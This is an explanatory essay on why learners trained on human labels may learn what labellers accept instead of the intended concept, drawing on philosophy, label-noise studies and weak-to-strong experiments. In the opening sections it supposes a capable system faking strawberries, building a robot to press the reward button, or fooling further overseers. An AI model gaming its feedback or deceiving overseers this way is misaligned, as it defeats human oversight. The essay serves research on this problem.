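# Learning what labellers accept instead of the intended concept

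## Labels, concepts and convincing fakes

A machine-learning system that learns a category from human judgements can learn a different category from the one its builders intended. It may learn what people take for a strawberry, and then treat a good plastic strawberry as the real thing. The example comes from *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), who imagines builders trying to give a future, highly capable system the modest task of putting a strawberry on the pedestal in front of its webcam.

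The builders train the system with examples. One person places objects on the pedestal, some of them strawberries and some not. A second person watches the scene and presses a button whenever she sees what looks to her like a strawberry. The system receives the webcam images and the button presses and uses them to form a concept of what it should produce. Later, in actual use, it supplies its own objects, and the builders want those to be strawberries.

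The system might make a plastic strawberry so realistic that the woman in charge of the button presses it. Or, as Yudkowsky also supposes, it might build a small robot that runs over and presses the button. Nobody wanted either outcome, but both would pass a check that only looks at whether the button was pressed. Adding a third person with an override button wouldn't obviously help, since a system able to fool one observer might model and fool the next.

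### What a classifier learns from

A classifier is a program that takes in an item, here a camera image, and returns a category, here "strawberry" or "not a strawberry". Its builders train it on examples rather than writing the sorting rule by hand. They attach an answer, called a label, to each example and run a training procedure that adjusts the program until its answers mostly match the labels. These labelled examples make up the training set. The classifier is useful only if it also gives right answers for items outside the training set, which is called generalisation. To estimate how well it does this, builders usually hold back some labelled examples as a test set and count the classifier's mistakes on them.

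The labeller is whoever supplies the judgement behind the label. In the strawberry example, that is the woman at the button, but it can also be a program standing in for a person.

A comment under *identify goal concept*, a companion entry on the same wiki, describes a concept as something that sorts states of the world, sharply or fuzzily, into positive and negative instances. The intended concept is the category that the people who set up the training want the classifier to learn. In the wiki entry's example, the desired object is a strawberry, "and not a fake plastic strawberry either", and perhaps a nontoxic one. The entry sets aside philosophical doubts about what "strawberry" ought to mean. It takes the view that people understand the word well enough as long as nobody is deliberately trying to fool them.

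### From the strawberry to the recorded label

A label is the last event in a series. In the simplest version the series runs:

strawberry → appearance → perception → belief → button press → recorded label

The strawberry on the pedestal has a certain look. The labeller sees that look, comes to believe that there is a strawberry in front of her, and presses the button, and the machine stores a positive label. Yudkowsky's version of this causal chain starts earlier, at the strawberry farm, and includes someone carrying the fruit to the pedestal. Earlier events in the chain are upstream and later events are downstream, so the farm is upstream of the strawberry and the labeller's belief is downstream of it. His title refers to this chain. The builders want to point at the strawberry, and the finger they point with is the labeller's judgement and button press.

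Light from the object on the pedestal reaches the labeller's eye and, separately, the webcam, and the system receives only the webcam's pixels. *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (Yudkowsky, 2016) treats this as a problem in its own right. The builders are trying to teach the system that one of the causes of the image is a strawberry. The system might instead learn that the arrangement of pixels is itself a strawberry, and then it could do its task by holding a picture of a strawberry up to its webcam.

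So there are several concepts, attached to different points of the chain, that would divide the training examples in the same way. If every strawberry in training came from a farm, looked right, convinced the labeller and got a button press, then all the concepts in the table below agree on every training example. They come apart on other items. (For the photograph, assume that the labeller is watching the pedestal itself and can see that somebody is holding up a picture.)

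| Concept | Strawberry from a windowsill pot | Plastic strawberry | Photograph held up to the webcam | Robot that presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comes from a strawberry farm | no | no | no | no |
| Is a strawberry | yes | no | no | no |
| Gives a strawberry-like webcam image | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Makes the labeller believe it is a strawberry | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ends in a button press | yes | yes | no | yes |

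The concept in the fourth row is observer-dependent: it is a learned category whose members are the things labellers would accept, whether or not those things belong to the intended concept. The plastic strawberry is a convincing fake, an item outside the intended concept that the labeller accepts as a member. The robot is a different problem, because it gets a positive label without anyone accepting anything.

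A convincing fake can arise without anyone intending to deceive. ImageNet, a collection of more than a million images in 1,000 classes that much of computer vision has relied on, contains a photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper". In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the validation set, the 50,000 images that researchers use for testing, and concluded that the snake is a sidewinder. The two species evolved separately to look nearly the same, and a non-expert can hardly tell them apart. The team confirmed the correction by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist based in Utah. The same viewers could not have found this evidence by looking at the picture for longer, because it concerns where the picture came from.

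What counts as a fake also depends on what the builders intend, and they may not have decided. The plastic strawberry would be acceptable to a builder who wanted strawberry-shaped decorations. Volkov and colleagues' labellers kept running into questions such as "is a toy gun a toy (or a gun)?" They added a separate mark, "rendition", for toys, drawings and other imitations, so that anyone using the labels can identify them.

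### Button presses in real datasets

The people who labelled ImageNet did a job much like that of the woman at the button. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how the dataset got its labels. ImageNet's creators chose a class, typed its name and synonyms into several search engines, and collected the images that came back. The search term became each image's proposed label. The creators then hired labellers through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them a description of the class with a grid of candidate images. The labellers selected every image that contained an object of that class, and an image stayed in the collection if a convincing majority of them selected it.

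The labellers never chose between classes and didn't know what the other classes were. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier. If a person who knows little about terriers sees a grid of dogs under the name of one breed, they will probably accept a similar breed too, so the check is likely to miss the search engine's mistake. The label records that a search engine returned the image for a certain word and that enough viewers accepted it.

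Volkov and colleagues estimate that about 12% of the original labels in the validation set are wrong. Their own labels came from seven trained people who were not subject experts and who could see suggestions from several models. The 12% therefore comes from comparing one set of human judgments with another, better-informed set, not with the objects themselves.

The labels in ObjectNet, another collection of test images, come from how people took the photographs rather than from a later viewer's opinion. So when a person checking ObjectNet calls a label wrong, part of the explanation may be that nobody could recognise the object from that photograph (*Hard or Mislabeled?*, 2026).

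Chatbots learn partly from the same kind of judgement as the button press, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to text, labellers picked the best of four responses, so the reward model learned from a record of their choices. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, accordingly calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

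### Systematic and random errors

Yudkowsky's example includes two different kinds of labelling error. In one, the labeller slips on a banana peel and accidentally presses the button, recording a scarf as a strawberry. In the other, somebody puts deceptively strawberry-shaped objects on the pedestal and she mistakes them for strawberries. Nobody could have predicted the first error from the scarf itself, but the second would happen again with the same object, and probably with a different labeller.

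The JCGM, the joint committee that publishes international guides to measurement science, defines systematic error as the component of measurement error that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements. It defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably.

Those definitions concern quantities such as lengths and weights. The entry for *systematic examination error* in IUPAC's international dictionary of chemistry terms extends the idea to sorting things into categories. In its example, the right answer is always B. One round of examinations gives C nine times, D eight times and E four times, and another gives C nine times, E four times and D not at all. Only the Cs and Es are systematic error, because they recur in both rounds.

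A systematic error, in this setting, is a labelling mistake that a classifier can learn because it is predictable from the item or the circumstances. A random error is a labelling mistake that the learner cannot predict from any information it has. Whether an error is systematic or random therefore depends on what information the learner receives. The banana-peel slip is random for a system that receives only images of the pedestal. If the same system can also see the control-room floor, the slip becomes partly predictable because, as Yudkowsky notes, a button press is more likely when there is a peel lying about.

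The circumstances of labelling can cause systematic errors even when no item is a convincing fake. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), which includes a field experiment in a working labelling operation, found that labellers systematically underestimate positives when positives are rare. One can predict this error from the proportion of positives in a batch, without looking at individual items.

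The usual remedy for unreliable labellers is to ask several and take the majority, which works well on random errors. If each of five labellers mislabels one item in ten, independently of the others, the majority will be wrong on fewer than one item in a hundred. But if all five mistake the same plastic strawberry for a real one, their unanimous label will be wrong. Volkov and colleagues point out that majority voting on crowd-sourced labels reduces random errors but not systematic biases. The underestimation of rare positives likewise persisted after simple pooling of the labellers' judgements.

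Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) make a similar distinction for people who score the output of AI models. They say that raters' habits distort scores in predictable ways, and that raters may be consistent but inaccurate. Yudkowsky later applied the idea to human feedback, describing raters' errors as "regular, compactly describable, predictable" in a passage quoted in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*.

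### Why the difference can stay out of sight

As long as the objects on the pedestal come from the supermarket, almost everything that looks like a strawberry is one. The intended concept and the observer-dependent concept then match on nearly every item, so counting mistakes gives a builder very little evidence about which one the system has learned.

A little arithmetic shows how little. Take two classifiers, f and g, and score both against the same labels. An item can affect the gap between their error rates only if f and g disagree about it, so

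|error rate of f − error rate of g| ≤ share of items on which f and g disagree.

Say that one object in 10,000 is a convincing fake and that the two classifiers disagree about nothing else. A test set of 1,000 objects drawn from the same source will then contain no fake at all about nine times in ten, and in those cases the two get exactly the same score. When a fake does turn up, the labeller by definition accepts it, so the test does not expose the observer-dependent classifier even then. (Yudkowsky goes further and holds that downstream concepts will fit the labels better, given a sufficiently capable learner.)

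Machine-learning researchers call the general form of this problem underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) uses the term for a training process that can return many classifiers which do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Using examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and other areas, the paper shows that such classifiers can behave very differently once in use. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) explains that training computes errors only on examples from the training domain, so it leaves performance elsewhere undetermined. It measures the degree of underspecification by how many ways there are to fit the same data and yet predict differently outside it. Both papers are about classifiers in general, not labellers who can be fooled, but the argument applies to them too,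 because "strawberry" and "what she would call a strawberry" both fit the data.

In Yudkowsky's example, the domain changes when the system starts supplying the objects. Before that, a person chose them, mostly from places where things that look like strawberries are real strawberries.

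## When a labeller's response settles the matter and when it is only evidence

A plastic strawberry can fool the labeller because whether something is a strawberry doesn't depend on her response. Suppose the builders instead want a classifier for funny cartoons, and she presses the button whenever a cartoon makes her laugh. It is hard to say what a convincing fake would be, because a cartoon that makes nearly everyone laugh but isn't funny sounds like a contradiction. For some categories, then, the things people accept may be exactly the things the builders want, and a classifier that learned to predict people's reactions would have learned the right concept.

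### Tracking a fact and fixing it

Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" for such concepts in 1989. The standard example is colour, and Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, puts it roughly like this:

X is red if and only if X would look red under normal conditions.

The statement is meant to hold a priori, meaning that anyone who understands the concept can see that it is true without doing experiments. It concerns how a thing would look, so a red stone is still red if nobody ever sees it, or if it looks brown at dusk. Even a response-dependent concept therefore differs from a record of what people have said.

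People can accept an "if and only if" statement and still disagree about which side explains the other. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love an action if and only if it is pious. Socrates thinks that the gods love it because it is pious, and Euthyphro thinks that it is pious because they love it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains how the philosopher Crispin Wright generalised their dispute. He starts from the formula

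x is F ↔ S judges that x is F, under certain conditions

and asks which side determines the other. If the left side does, the judgement tracks a fact that was there anyway. If the right side does, the judgement fixes the fact. On this view our best judgements determine whether a mailbox is red, but they "merely detect" whether a table is square, in the words of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-realist views of objectivity*.

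Whether our responses make a thing red depends on what "normal" means, as Wright points out in his 1987 lecture *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism*. They do if "normal" is statistical and refers to most people in the conditions that usually obtain. But "normal" can also mean that nothing is interfering with the observer's capacity to detect red, in which case the thing is already red and our responses follow from that.

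On the statistical reading, a thing is a strawberry if and only if most people would call it one in ordinary light, from an ordinary distance, without cutting it open. That is false, because most people would also call a plastic strawberry a strawberry under those conditions. On the other reading, a thing is a strawberry if and only if people would call it one when nothing stops them from telling. That is true but of no use to the builders, who would already have to know what a strawberry is to know which conditions qualify. Pettit therefore requires that the conditions be specified independently, and not simply as whatever conditions guarantee the right answer. Wright's conditions for colour meet this requirement. They include an object in full view and not too far away, the light of a cloudy summer noon, and an attentive observer with normal eyesight.

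Johnston came to doubt that many concepts are response-dependent in his original sense. People want to say that a thing looks red because it is red, and that is hard to say if being red just is the tendency to look red. Pettit prefers a theory on which "red" may refer to an ordinary physical property, such as the way a surface reflects light. People's responses explain why the word refers to that property, since they learned the word by relying on how things look. It is plausible that "strawberry" works in a similar way, because people learn the word from things that look a certain way, yet it refers to a fruit. The builders can likewise use a labeller's reactions to pick out strawberries without wanting a classifier that predicts those reactions.

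Philosophers still disagree about where to draw the line. *Primary qualities, secondary qualities and the truth about intention* (2008) argues that Wright's case for treating truths about a person's intentions as dependent on judgement would also apply to truths about shape, which he wants to keep independent of judgement.

### Would she take the label back?

A builder who can't wait for that dispute to end can run a rougher test by telling the labeller how the item was made and seeing whether she withdraws her verdict.

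If a labeller learns that the object she called a strawberry came out of a mould, she takes the label back and says she was wrong all along, although the object looks the same. Its appearance was only her evidence that it was a strawberry, and the builders want the classifier to learn the concept of a strawberry.

If the labeller learns that a committee or a computer program wrote the cartoon's caption, she may think less of it, but she has little reason to say that it was never funny. She might withdraw her judgement if she learned that she had misread the caption, or that she laughed only because everyone around her was laughing. These facts are about her and her circumstances, and the philosophical account allows for them. In Wright's version for humour, a thing is funny if and only if it is disposed to amuse people in suitable circumstances, and he leaves open whether to say "many", "most"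 or "normal" people. So a labeller can press the button for a cartoon that isn't funny, even though people's amusement is what makes cartoons funny.

The test gives no firm answer in some cases. A labeller might laugh at a video of a man falling off a ladder, then stop finding it funny when she learns that he broke his back. The new information changed her response, but it may not have shown that her first response was wrong.

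Disagreement between labellers gives a second kind of evidence. Wright proposes that when two people disagree about a factual matter, at least one of them must have faulty or incomplete data or be judging it badly, unless the words are vague or the two reasonably demand different amounts of evidence. Two people can disagree about a joke without any such fault, because they have different senses of humour. Someone who believes in objective funniness can reply that one of them is failing to detect the humour, but Wright says they must then explain how people detect it. A method that infers one true label from several conflicting ones, such as Dawid and Skene's, is therefore better suited to labelling strawberries than to labelling jokes.

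"Offensive" is harder than either, because people use it for more than one concept. King, in *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory*, divides response-dependence theories into dispositional ones, about the responses a thing tends to produce, and fittingness ones, about the responses it merits. Calling a message offensive may therefore mean that it offends most of its readers or that it merits offence. Suppose a labeller marks a message as offensive and then learns that its author was quoting an insult in order to report it. Her label stands if the question was whether readers who see only the message would take offence, but she will probably withdraw it if the question was whether offence is warranted. Her original label was good evidence on the first question but poor evidence on the second, so the builders have to say which one they were asking.

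### What the labeller would say after learning more

Defining the intended concept as what the labeller would say if she knew more might keep her judgement as the standard while still excluding fakes.

Suppose a person looks at objects and decides whether each one is a tree. Her procedure for deciding is mostly unconscious, and a good enough fake can fool it because she doesn't know enough biology. But she is trying to pick out real trees, and she would endorse some ways of improving her judgement, such as studying a biology textbook. Let V(x, t) be her verdict on object x after an amount t of such study. The proposal is that x counts as a tree if V(x, t) settles on "yes" as t grows.

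Her verdict might keep changing as she reads, settle on something that nobody meant by a tree, or take far too long to settle, given the limits of human intelligence. None of this is a serious worry for the plastic strawberry, since cutting it open would show in seconds that it's fake. These problems become serious when the relevant facts are difficult or the person's way of learning is unreliable.

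Even successful study can change a person's concept as well as their verdict. Someone who learns botany may stop calling a banana plant a tree, because it has no woody trunk. She may have discovered that banana plants were never trees in her original sense of the word, or she may have adopted the botanists' sense. If she has adopted the botanists' sense, her later verdict does not improve on her earlier one, because the two apply different concepts.

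For a response-dependent concept, further study can also spoil the response. Wright's account of colour faces a comparable difficulty, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a chameleon. A red chameleon sits in the dark on a green carpet. To judge its colour properly, an observer must turn on the light, but in the light it turns green. The observer's best judgement is then "green", although the chameleon was red before the light came on. Explaining a joke can similarly spoil a listener's amusement, so the person who has studied a joke most closely is not obviously the best judge of whether it is funny.

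Robert Miles, in *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, objects to one aim of a research proposal called ELK ("eliciting latent knowledge"), which is to teach a system human concepts without teaching it human values. The training questions would be objective, such as whether a diamond is on a pedestal, and people would use the answers to decide for themselves which plans they liked. Miles claims that such a dataset can't determine how to apply the concepts in situations far from the training examples. He argues that people revise their categories when they meet something novel enough, and that how they revise them depends on what they care about, which the dataset leaves out.

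Strawberry flesh grown in a vat, without a plant, would be a case of this kind. Someone who wants dessert might count it as strawberry, but someone who wants seeds might not. Their present concept of strawberry may not settle the question, however much they learn about the vat.

Miles offers an argument rather than a proof, and it applies more to strange cases than to ordinary fakes. The labeller doesn't need to consult her values to reject the plastic strawberry, because her concept of a strawberry already excludes it. She only needs to learn that it is plastic.

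### The question changes the label

People's purposes can affect their labels in ordinary cases too. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) compared people's descriptions of an item with their judgments of whether it breaks a rule.

The researchers invented four rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each rule, they used 2,000 photographs or short texts and recruited labellers through Mechanical Turk. In the descriptive condition, 20 people per item said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted marking any feature as a judgement that the item broke the rule. In the normative condition, 20 other people per item read the rule, said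 whether the item broke it, and then selected the features that justified their answer.

The descriptive procedure produced more violations for all four rules, although the two procedures should logically give the same result. The average gap in the share of labellers finding a violation was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. For 11 of the 12 features, labellers judging violations were also less likely to mark the feature itself. The share of items with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals, and was 63% among the meals that people disagreed about most.

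The descriptive labels still differed from the normative ones when the researchers told a further group of descriptive labellers about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. They tested this because people who read the rule might have known more about the situation, and an outfit might show a lot of skin for an office but not for a party. It also made no significant difference whether the question was about violating the rule or complying with it, or whether people gave their verdict before or after listing the features.

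Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against normative labels for new items. The classifiers trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and wrongly classified more items as violations. The loss of accuracy was about the same as from adding 20% to 40% label noise or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. Results for the comments varied considerably between training runs, and some of the differences were not significant under every test.

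The classifiers trained on descriptive labels did worse because the researchers counted the normative labels as correct. That is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce the decisions people make when they apply a rule. Someone who thinks the features alone determine whether the rule is broken could instead treat the normative labellers' leniency as a systematic error. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which way of judging is correct. They suggest that normative labellers give the item the benefit of the doubt because a wrong accusation can harm someone in a way that a wrong description does not. The experiment did not test this explanation.

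### When the labeller is a language model

A language model used in place of a human labeller already has its own concept of the category. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, studied nine models on datasets that define toxic or hateful language differently. The same researchers explain in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026) that "you are awful at this" may count as toxic in an online game but not under a definition of hate speech that requires an attack on a protected group.

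Researchers asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how close the explanation came to each dataset's official definition. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 across 54 pairings of model and dataset after allowing for differences between the datasets. Three measures of whether a model had memorised the texts showed no positive relation with accuracy.

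Casanova and colleagues found that definitions, examples and automatically improved prompts corrected only 34.8% of the errors a model made when given just the category's name. They counted any departure from the dataset's human labels as an error, so some of the uncorrected errors may be cases where the human was wrong. The study's nine models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may follow definitions better.

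The models responded to definitions, including unsuitable ones. When the researchers substituted a definition from another dataset, the models gave fewer positive labels if it was narrower and more if it was broader, but their stated confidence hardly changed. Keeping only the confident labels would therefore not filter out labels for the wrong concept.

### What the classifier ought to learn

For strawberries, the classifier should learn to identify the object, using the labels as evidence of what it is. Its answer should differ from the labeller's whenever she is fooled. To reward this, the builders need some labels from a better source than her view of the pedestal, such as a record of where each object came from.

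If the builders want funny cartoons, a classifier that predicts amusement has the right target, but it shouldn't reproduce every button press. Labellers sometimes press the button because they misread the caption or because other people are laughing. The builders have to decide whose amusement counts and under what circumstances. Those choices also rule out some shortcuts, such as giving the audience nitrous oxide, which would make people laugh without making the cartoon any funnier.

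When labellers judge whether something is offensive or breaks a rule, builders should decide what to ask them before choosing a classifier. To learn what readers will find hurtful, builders should ask a sample of those readers. To enforce a policy, they should show labellers the policy and tell them that they are judging violations. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that people who publish datasets disclose the wording they gave labellers, and that users test a model on labels from the kind of judgement it will have to make.

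Builders who choose the better-informed labeller's response as their standard have to specify what she gets to learn and when she may stop investigating. They can check what she would say after cutting a strawberry open by using real strawberries, but they can check what she would say "in the end" only if her investigation ends.

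## Why the observer-dependent concept can fit the labels better

The two concepts fit the labels equally well until the training set includes a few plastic strawberries that the labeller accepted. Only the observer-dependent concept matches those labels, so training a learner only to match the labels favours that concept over the intended one.

Yudkowsky argues that a concept attached to a late point in the causal chain already takes the earlier points into account. If being a strawberry makes the labeller press the button, then "things that get the button pressed" will include the strawberries. But nothing about strawberries or strawberry farms can explain why she pressed the button for a piece of plastic. He concludes that downstream concepts should separate the training examples better, and that the best model is "whatever makes the positive-instance button be pressed". His argument requires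 the learner to understand the later parts of the chain. A system might learn about fruit early and about human psychology much later, in which case the problem would first appear when the system was already very capable.

### The inequality behind the argument

Information theory gives an exact version. Let C be whether the object is a strawberry, A how it appears to the labeller, and Y the label. The conditional entropy H(Y|C) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains on average about the label once we know C:

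H(Y|C) = −Σ p(c, y) log₂ p(y|c)

It is zero if C settles the label, and one bit if the label is still a coin toss. Now suppose that C affects the label only through A. Then

H(Y|A) = H(Y|A, C) ≤ H(Y|C).

The equality holds because, if we know exactly how the object looked to her, we learn nothing more about her label by finding out what the object really was. The inequality holds because extra information, here the appearance, never increases uncertainty on average. The two ends are equal only if appearance makes no difference to the label both among strawberries and among non-strawberries.

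The same reasoning applies to later steps in the chain that produces the label. The labeller's belief predicts the label at least as well as the appearance does, and her button press predicts it at least as well as her belief. The recorded label, at the end of the chain, predicts itself perfectly, but a classifier can't use it to make predictions because it isn't part of the input.

The assumption that C acts only through A can fail. If the labeller bought the fruit herself, she knows that a squashed strawberry is a strawberry even when it no longer looks like one. Her labels then depend directly on what the fruit is, not only on how it looks, and the intended concept may fit them better than any concept based on appearance.

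### Ten thousand objects

Suppose a training set of 10,000 objects includes 200 replicas. The labeller accepts 180 of them and rejects the other 20, which have a visible seam. She makes no other mistakes.

| Kind of object | Number | Labelled "strawberry" | Wrong labels predicted by the intended concept | Wrong labels predicted by the observer-dependent concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberries | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
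| Plainly something else | 4,800 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replicas | 200 | 180 | 180 | 0 |

The intended concept disagrees with 1.8% of the labels, while the observer-dependent concept agrees with all of them. The intended concept is right about the object in all 180 disagreements, but a learner that has only the labels counts them as errors.

Classifiers usually output probabilities, so it is fairer to let each concept state how likely a positive label is. The intended concept can be certain about the 5,000 strawberries. Among the other 5,000 objects, 180 have positive labels, so the best it can do is to give each of them a probability of 3.6%. Recording their labels then takes

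5,000 × (−0.036 log₂ 0.036 − 0.964 log₂ 0.964) ≈ 1,118 bits,

or about 0.112 bits for each of the 10,000 labels. The observer-dependent concept needs no extra bits. If the learner could recognise replicas but couldn't see which ones had a seam, it would need about 94 bits for the 200 replicas, and would still be more than 1,000 bits ahead.

A concept that fits the labels better can also be more complicated. One way to weigh fit against complexity is to add the bits needed to describe the concept to the bits needed to record the labels once the concept is known, and to prefer the smaller total. Suppose a model of what the labeller would accept takes 5,000 more bits to describe than the concept of a strawberry, but saves 0.1118 bits per label. With 10,000 labels, the intended concept still has the smaller total, by about 3,900 bits. The saving grows with every label while the description stays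 the same length, so the labeller model has the smaller total after about 44,700 labels (5,000 divided by 0.1118). With one tenth as many accepted replicas, this point moves to roughly 290,000 labels. If no replicas are in the data, the labeller model saves nothing and the intended concept always has the smaller total.

The figure of 5,000 bits is invented, and the difference could even have the opposite sign. A learner doesn't need a theory of the labeller's mind to match her labels. The description "red, heart-shaped and covered in small seeds" might match them nearly as well, and the extra bits might instead be needed to tell fruit from good plastic imitations. Real training methods also don't add up bits like this, and which concept they favour when both fit is a separate question.

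### Random errors give no such advantage

Suppose instead that there are no replicas and the labeller accidentally mislabels 180 of the 5,000 non-strawberries. The intended concept again needs about 1,118 bits for the labels. This time no other concept can do better, because nothing available to the learner predicts the mistakes. The learner could store a list of the 180 objects, but specifying which 180 of the 5,000 they are takes about 1,113 bits, so the list uses practically as many bits as it saves. It also wouldn't help with new objects.

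Random errors can even favour the intended concept. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why random classification noise preserves the expected ordering of candidate concepts from best to worst. If each correct label flips with the same probability η, below one half, then a concept that is wrong about a share r of the objects will on average disagree with a share

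η + (1 − 2η)r

of the labels. Take a labeller who always knows what she is looking at but presses the wrong button 10% of the time. The intended concept disagrees with 10% of her labels. A concept that also accepts 180 replicas in 10,000 objects disagrees with 11.44%. More data makes this gap easier to see, whereas with a labeller who is taken in by replicas more data makes the wrong concept's lead easier to see.

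Noise of this kind slows learning. In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) derive a formula for independent errors. By this formula, if both answers are equally common, a yes-or-no label with a 10% chance of being flipped carries about 53% of the information in a correct one. A builder could make up for that by collecting about twice as many labels.

Human errors often depend on the item, the labeller and the circumstances, as *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) points out.

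### Experiments with the two kinds of error

An appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tests the difference directly. In the main experiments, a strong language model (the student) learns from labels written by a weaker one (the teacher), and the researchers check whether the student becomes more accurate than the teacher. For the appendix, they took the internal features that a mid-sized model of the GPT-4 family computes for a set of science questions. The teacher was a linear classifier that could use only some of these features. The student could use more, so it could copy every mistake the teacher made. It copied most of them and was hardly more accurate than the teacher. The researchers then made a second set of labels by flipping correct ones at random until the set was exactly as inaccurate as the teacher's. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than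 the labels themselves.

They also combined the two, adding random flips to one teacher's labels. The student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so its accuracy was close to that teacher's accuracy before the flips.

In another test on full language models, the researchers made the labeller's verdict as easy to predict as possible by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the weak model's answer. Students then recovered 0.2% of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and that of a strong model trained on correct labels, compared with about 20% in the ordinary set-up.

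In these experiments, 2023 models learned from other models. In the ordinary set-up, the strongest students copied the weak model's mistakes less than smaller students did. The researchers didn't expect this, and they warn that it may not hold for human labellers, because language models learn from human text and may become very good at predicting what people will say. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives several reasons why a student might not absorb all its teacher's errors: greater capacity in the student, stronger regularisation (a penalty that discourages complicated solutions), stopping the training early, and having too few labels to pin down the teacher's exact behaviour. These findings don't contradict the inequality, which concerns the best fit a concept could achieve, not what a particular training run will find.

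With image classifiers, the effect of label errors depends on how common the correct label is relative to each wrong one. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) replaced some of the correct labels in a standard set of photographs with the next class on the list, so the errors for a given class all named the same wrong class. Accuracy held up when such errors were uncommon but collapsed at high error rates. With ten classes and half the labels wrong, errors of this kind make the wrong label as common as the correct one, whereas if the errors were spread evenly over the other nine classes, the correct label would still be nine times as common as any other.

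Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of error on medical images, using labels from BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images to text. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. On tissue samples, classifiers trained on BiomedCLIP's labels scored 0.09 to 0.11 lower than classifiers trained on labels with the same number of random errors. On photographs of skin lesions, the difference was 0.08 to 0.20. Larger classifiers did not help. When BiomedCLIP's labels dominated the training data for the tissue samples, six networks scored within 0.024 of each other, even though the largest was eleven times the size of the smallest.

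On chest X-rays, though, BiomedCLIP's errors did less harm than random ones, by 0.03 to 0.04. Xu and colleagues explain that the model could only tell normal X-rays from abnormal ones, so it gave many wrong labels for individual diseases. But "abnormal" is still informative when diseases tend to occur together, and randomly flipping labels destroys that information. Systematic errors therefore don't always reduce accuracy more than random errors at the same rate, but they always have a pattern that a model can learn.

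### Causes that the learner cannot see

Yudkowsky's claim about the button needs some qualification when the learner's input is limited. Any concept the learner forms is a function of its input, such as the webcam image, so the concept can't predict the label better than the full input does. For a system that sees only the pedestal, and not the banana peel on the control-room floor, the best model of the labels is the best prediction of a button press from an image of the pedestal.

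The same limit can leave the learner unable to distinguish the two concepts. If the 180 accepted replicas also look just like strawberries to the webcam, the learner will accept them whichever concept it is learning, so the labels can't count against the intended one. The observer-dependent concept has its 1,118-bit advantage only if the learner can tell the replicas from strawberries when the labeller can't, perhaps because it also has a scale under the pedestal. Then it can represent both "strawberry" and "what she would call a strawberry", and the second fits the labels better. So the argument matters most for systems that have more information about the objects than their labellers do.

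### A proof with causal diagrams

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies systems of this kind. It addresses eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a system to report what it knows, including facts its developers can't observe. The paper uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions the system makes, and diamonds for the utility it receives in training. An arrow into a square means that the system has the information at the arrow's source when it decides.

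One of their examples is a system that judges whether pieces of code are correct. In the diagram, one circle stands for whether the code is correct, a square stands for the system's answer, and another circle stands for the verdict of whoever checks the answer, here an engineer acting as the labeller. Training gives the system a utility of 1 if its answer matches the engineer's best guess and 0 otherwise. If the engineer can't directly observe whether the code is correct, no arrow goes directly from the code's correctness to the utility, and training can reward a true answer only as far as the engineer recognises it as true.

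They define an honest answer as the one the system itself considers most probable. Such an answer can be false, just as a football referee is honest when he gives a player offside because he trusts a linesman's mistaken report. But they prove that a sufficiently capable system with enough information will make correct best guesses, so its honest answers will be the true ones. Rewarding true answers would then amount to rewarding honesty, if the person giving the rewards could always recognise which answers are true.

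To deal with fallible labellers, Friedl and colleagues define a learnable mistake. A labeller makes one if, for some question in training,

the most probable verdict, given what the system sees ≠ the most probable truth, given what the system sees.

In the strawberry example, a system with a scale can detect that an object looks like fruit but weighs as much as plastic. The object is most probably a replica, but the labeller's most probable verdict is "strawberry", because she accepts 180 of the 200 replicas. Her finger slips don't count as learnable mistakes, because her most probable verdict on a scarf is still "not a strawberry". The definition is stricter than the entropy argument. If she accepted only 40% of the replicas, her most probable verdict would be correct and there would be no learnable mistake, but a learner that outputs probabilities could still fit the labels better by accounting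 for those errors.

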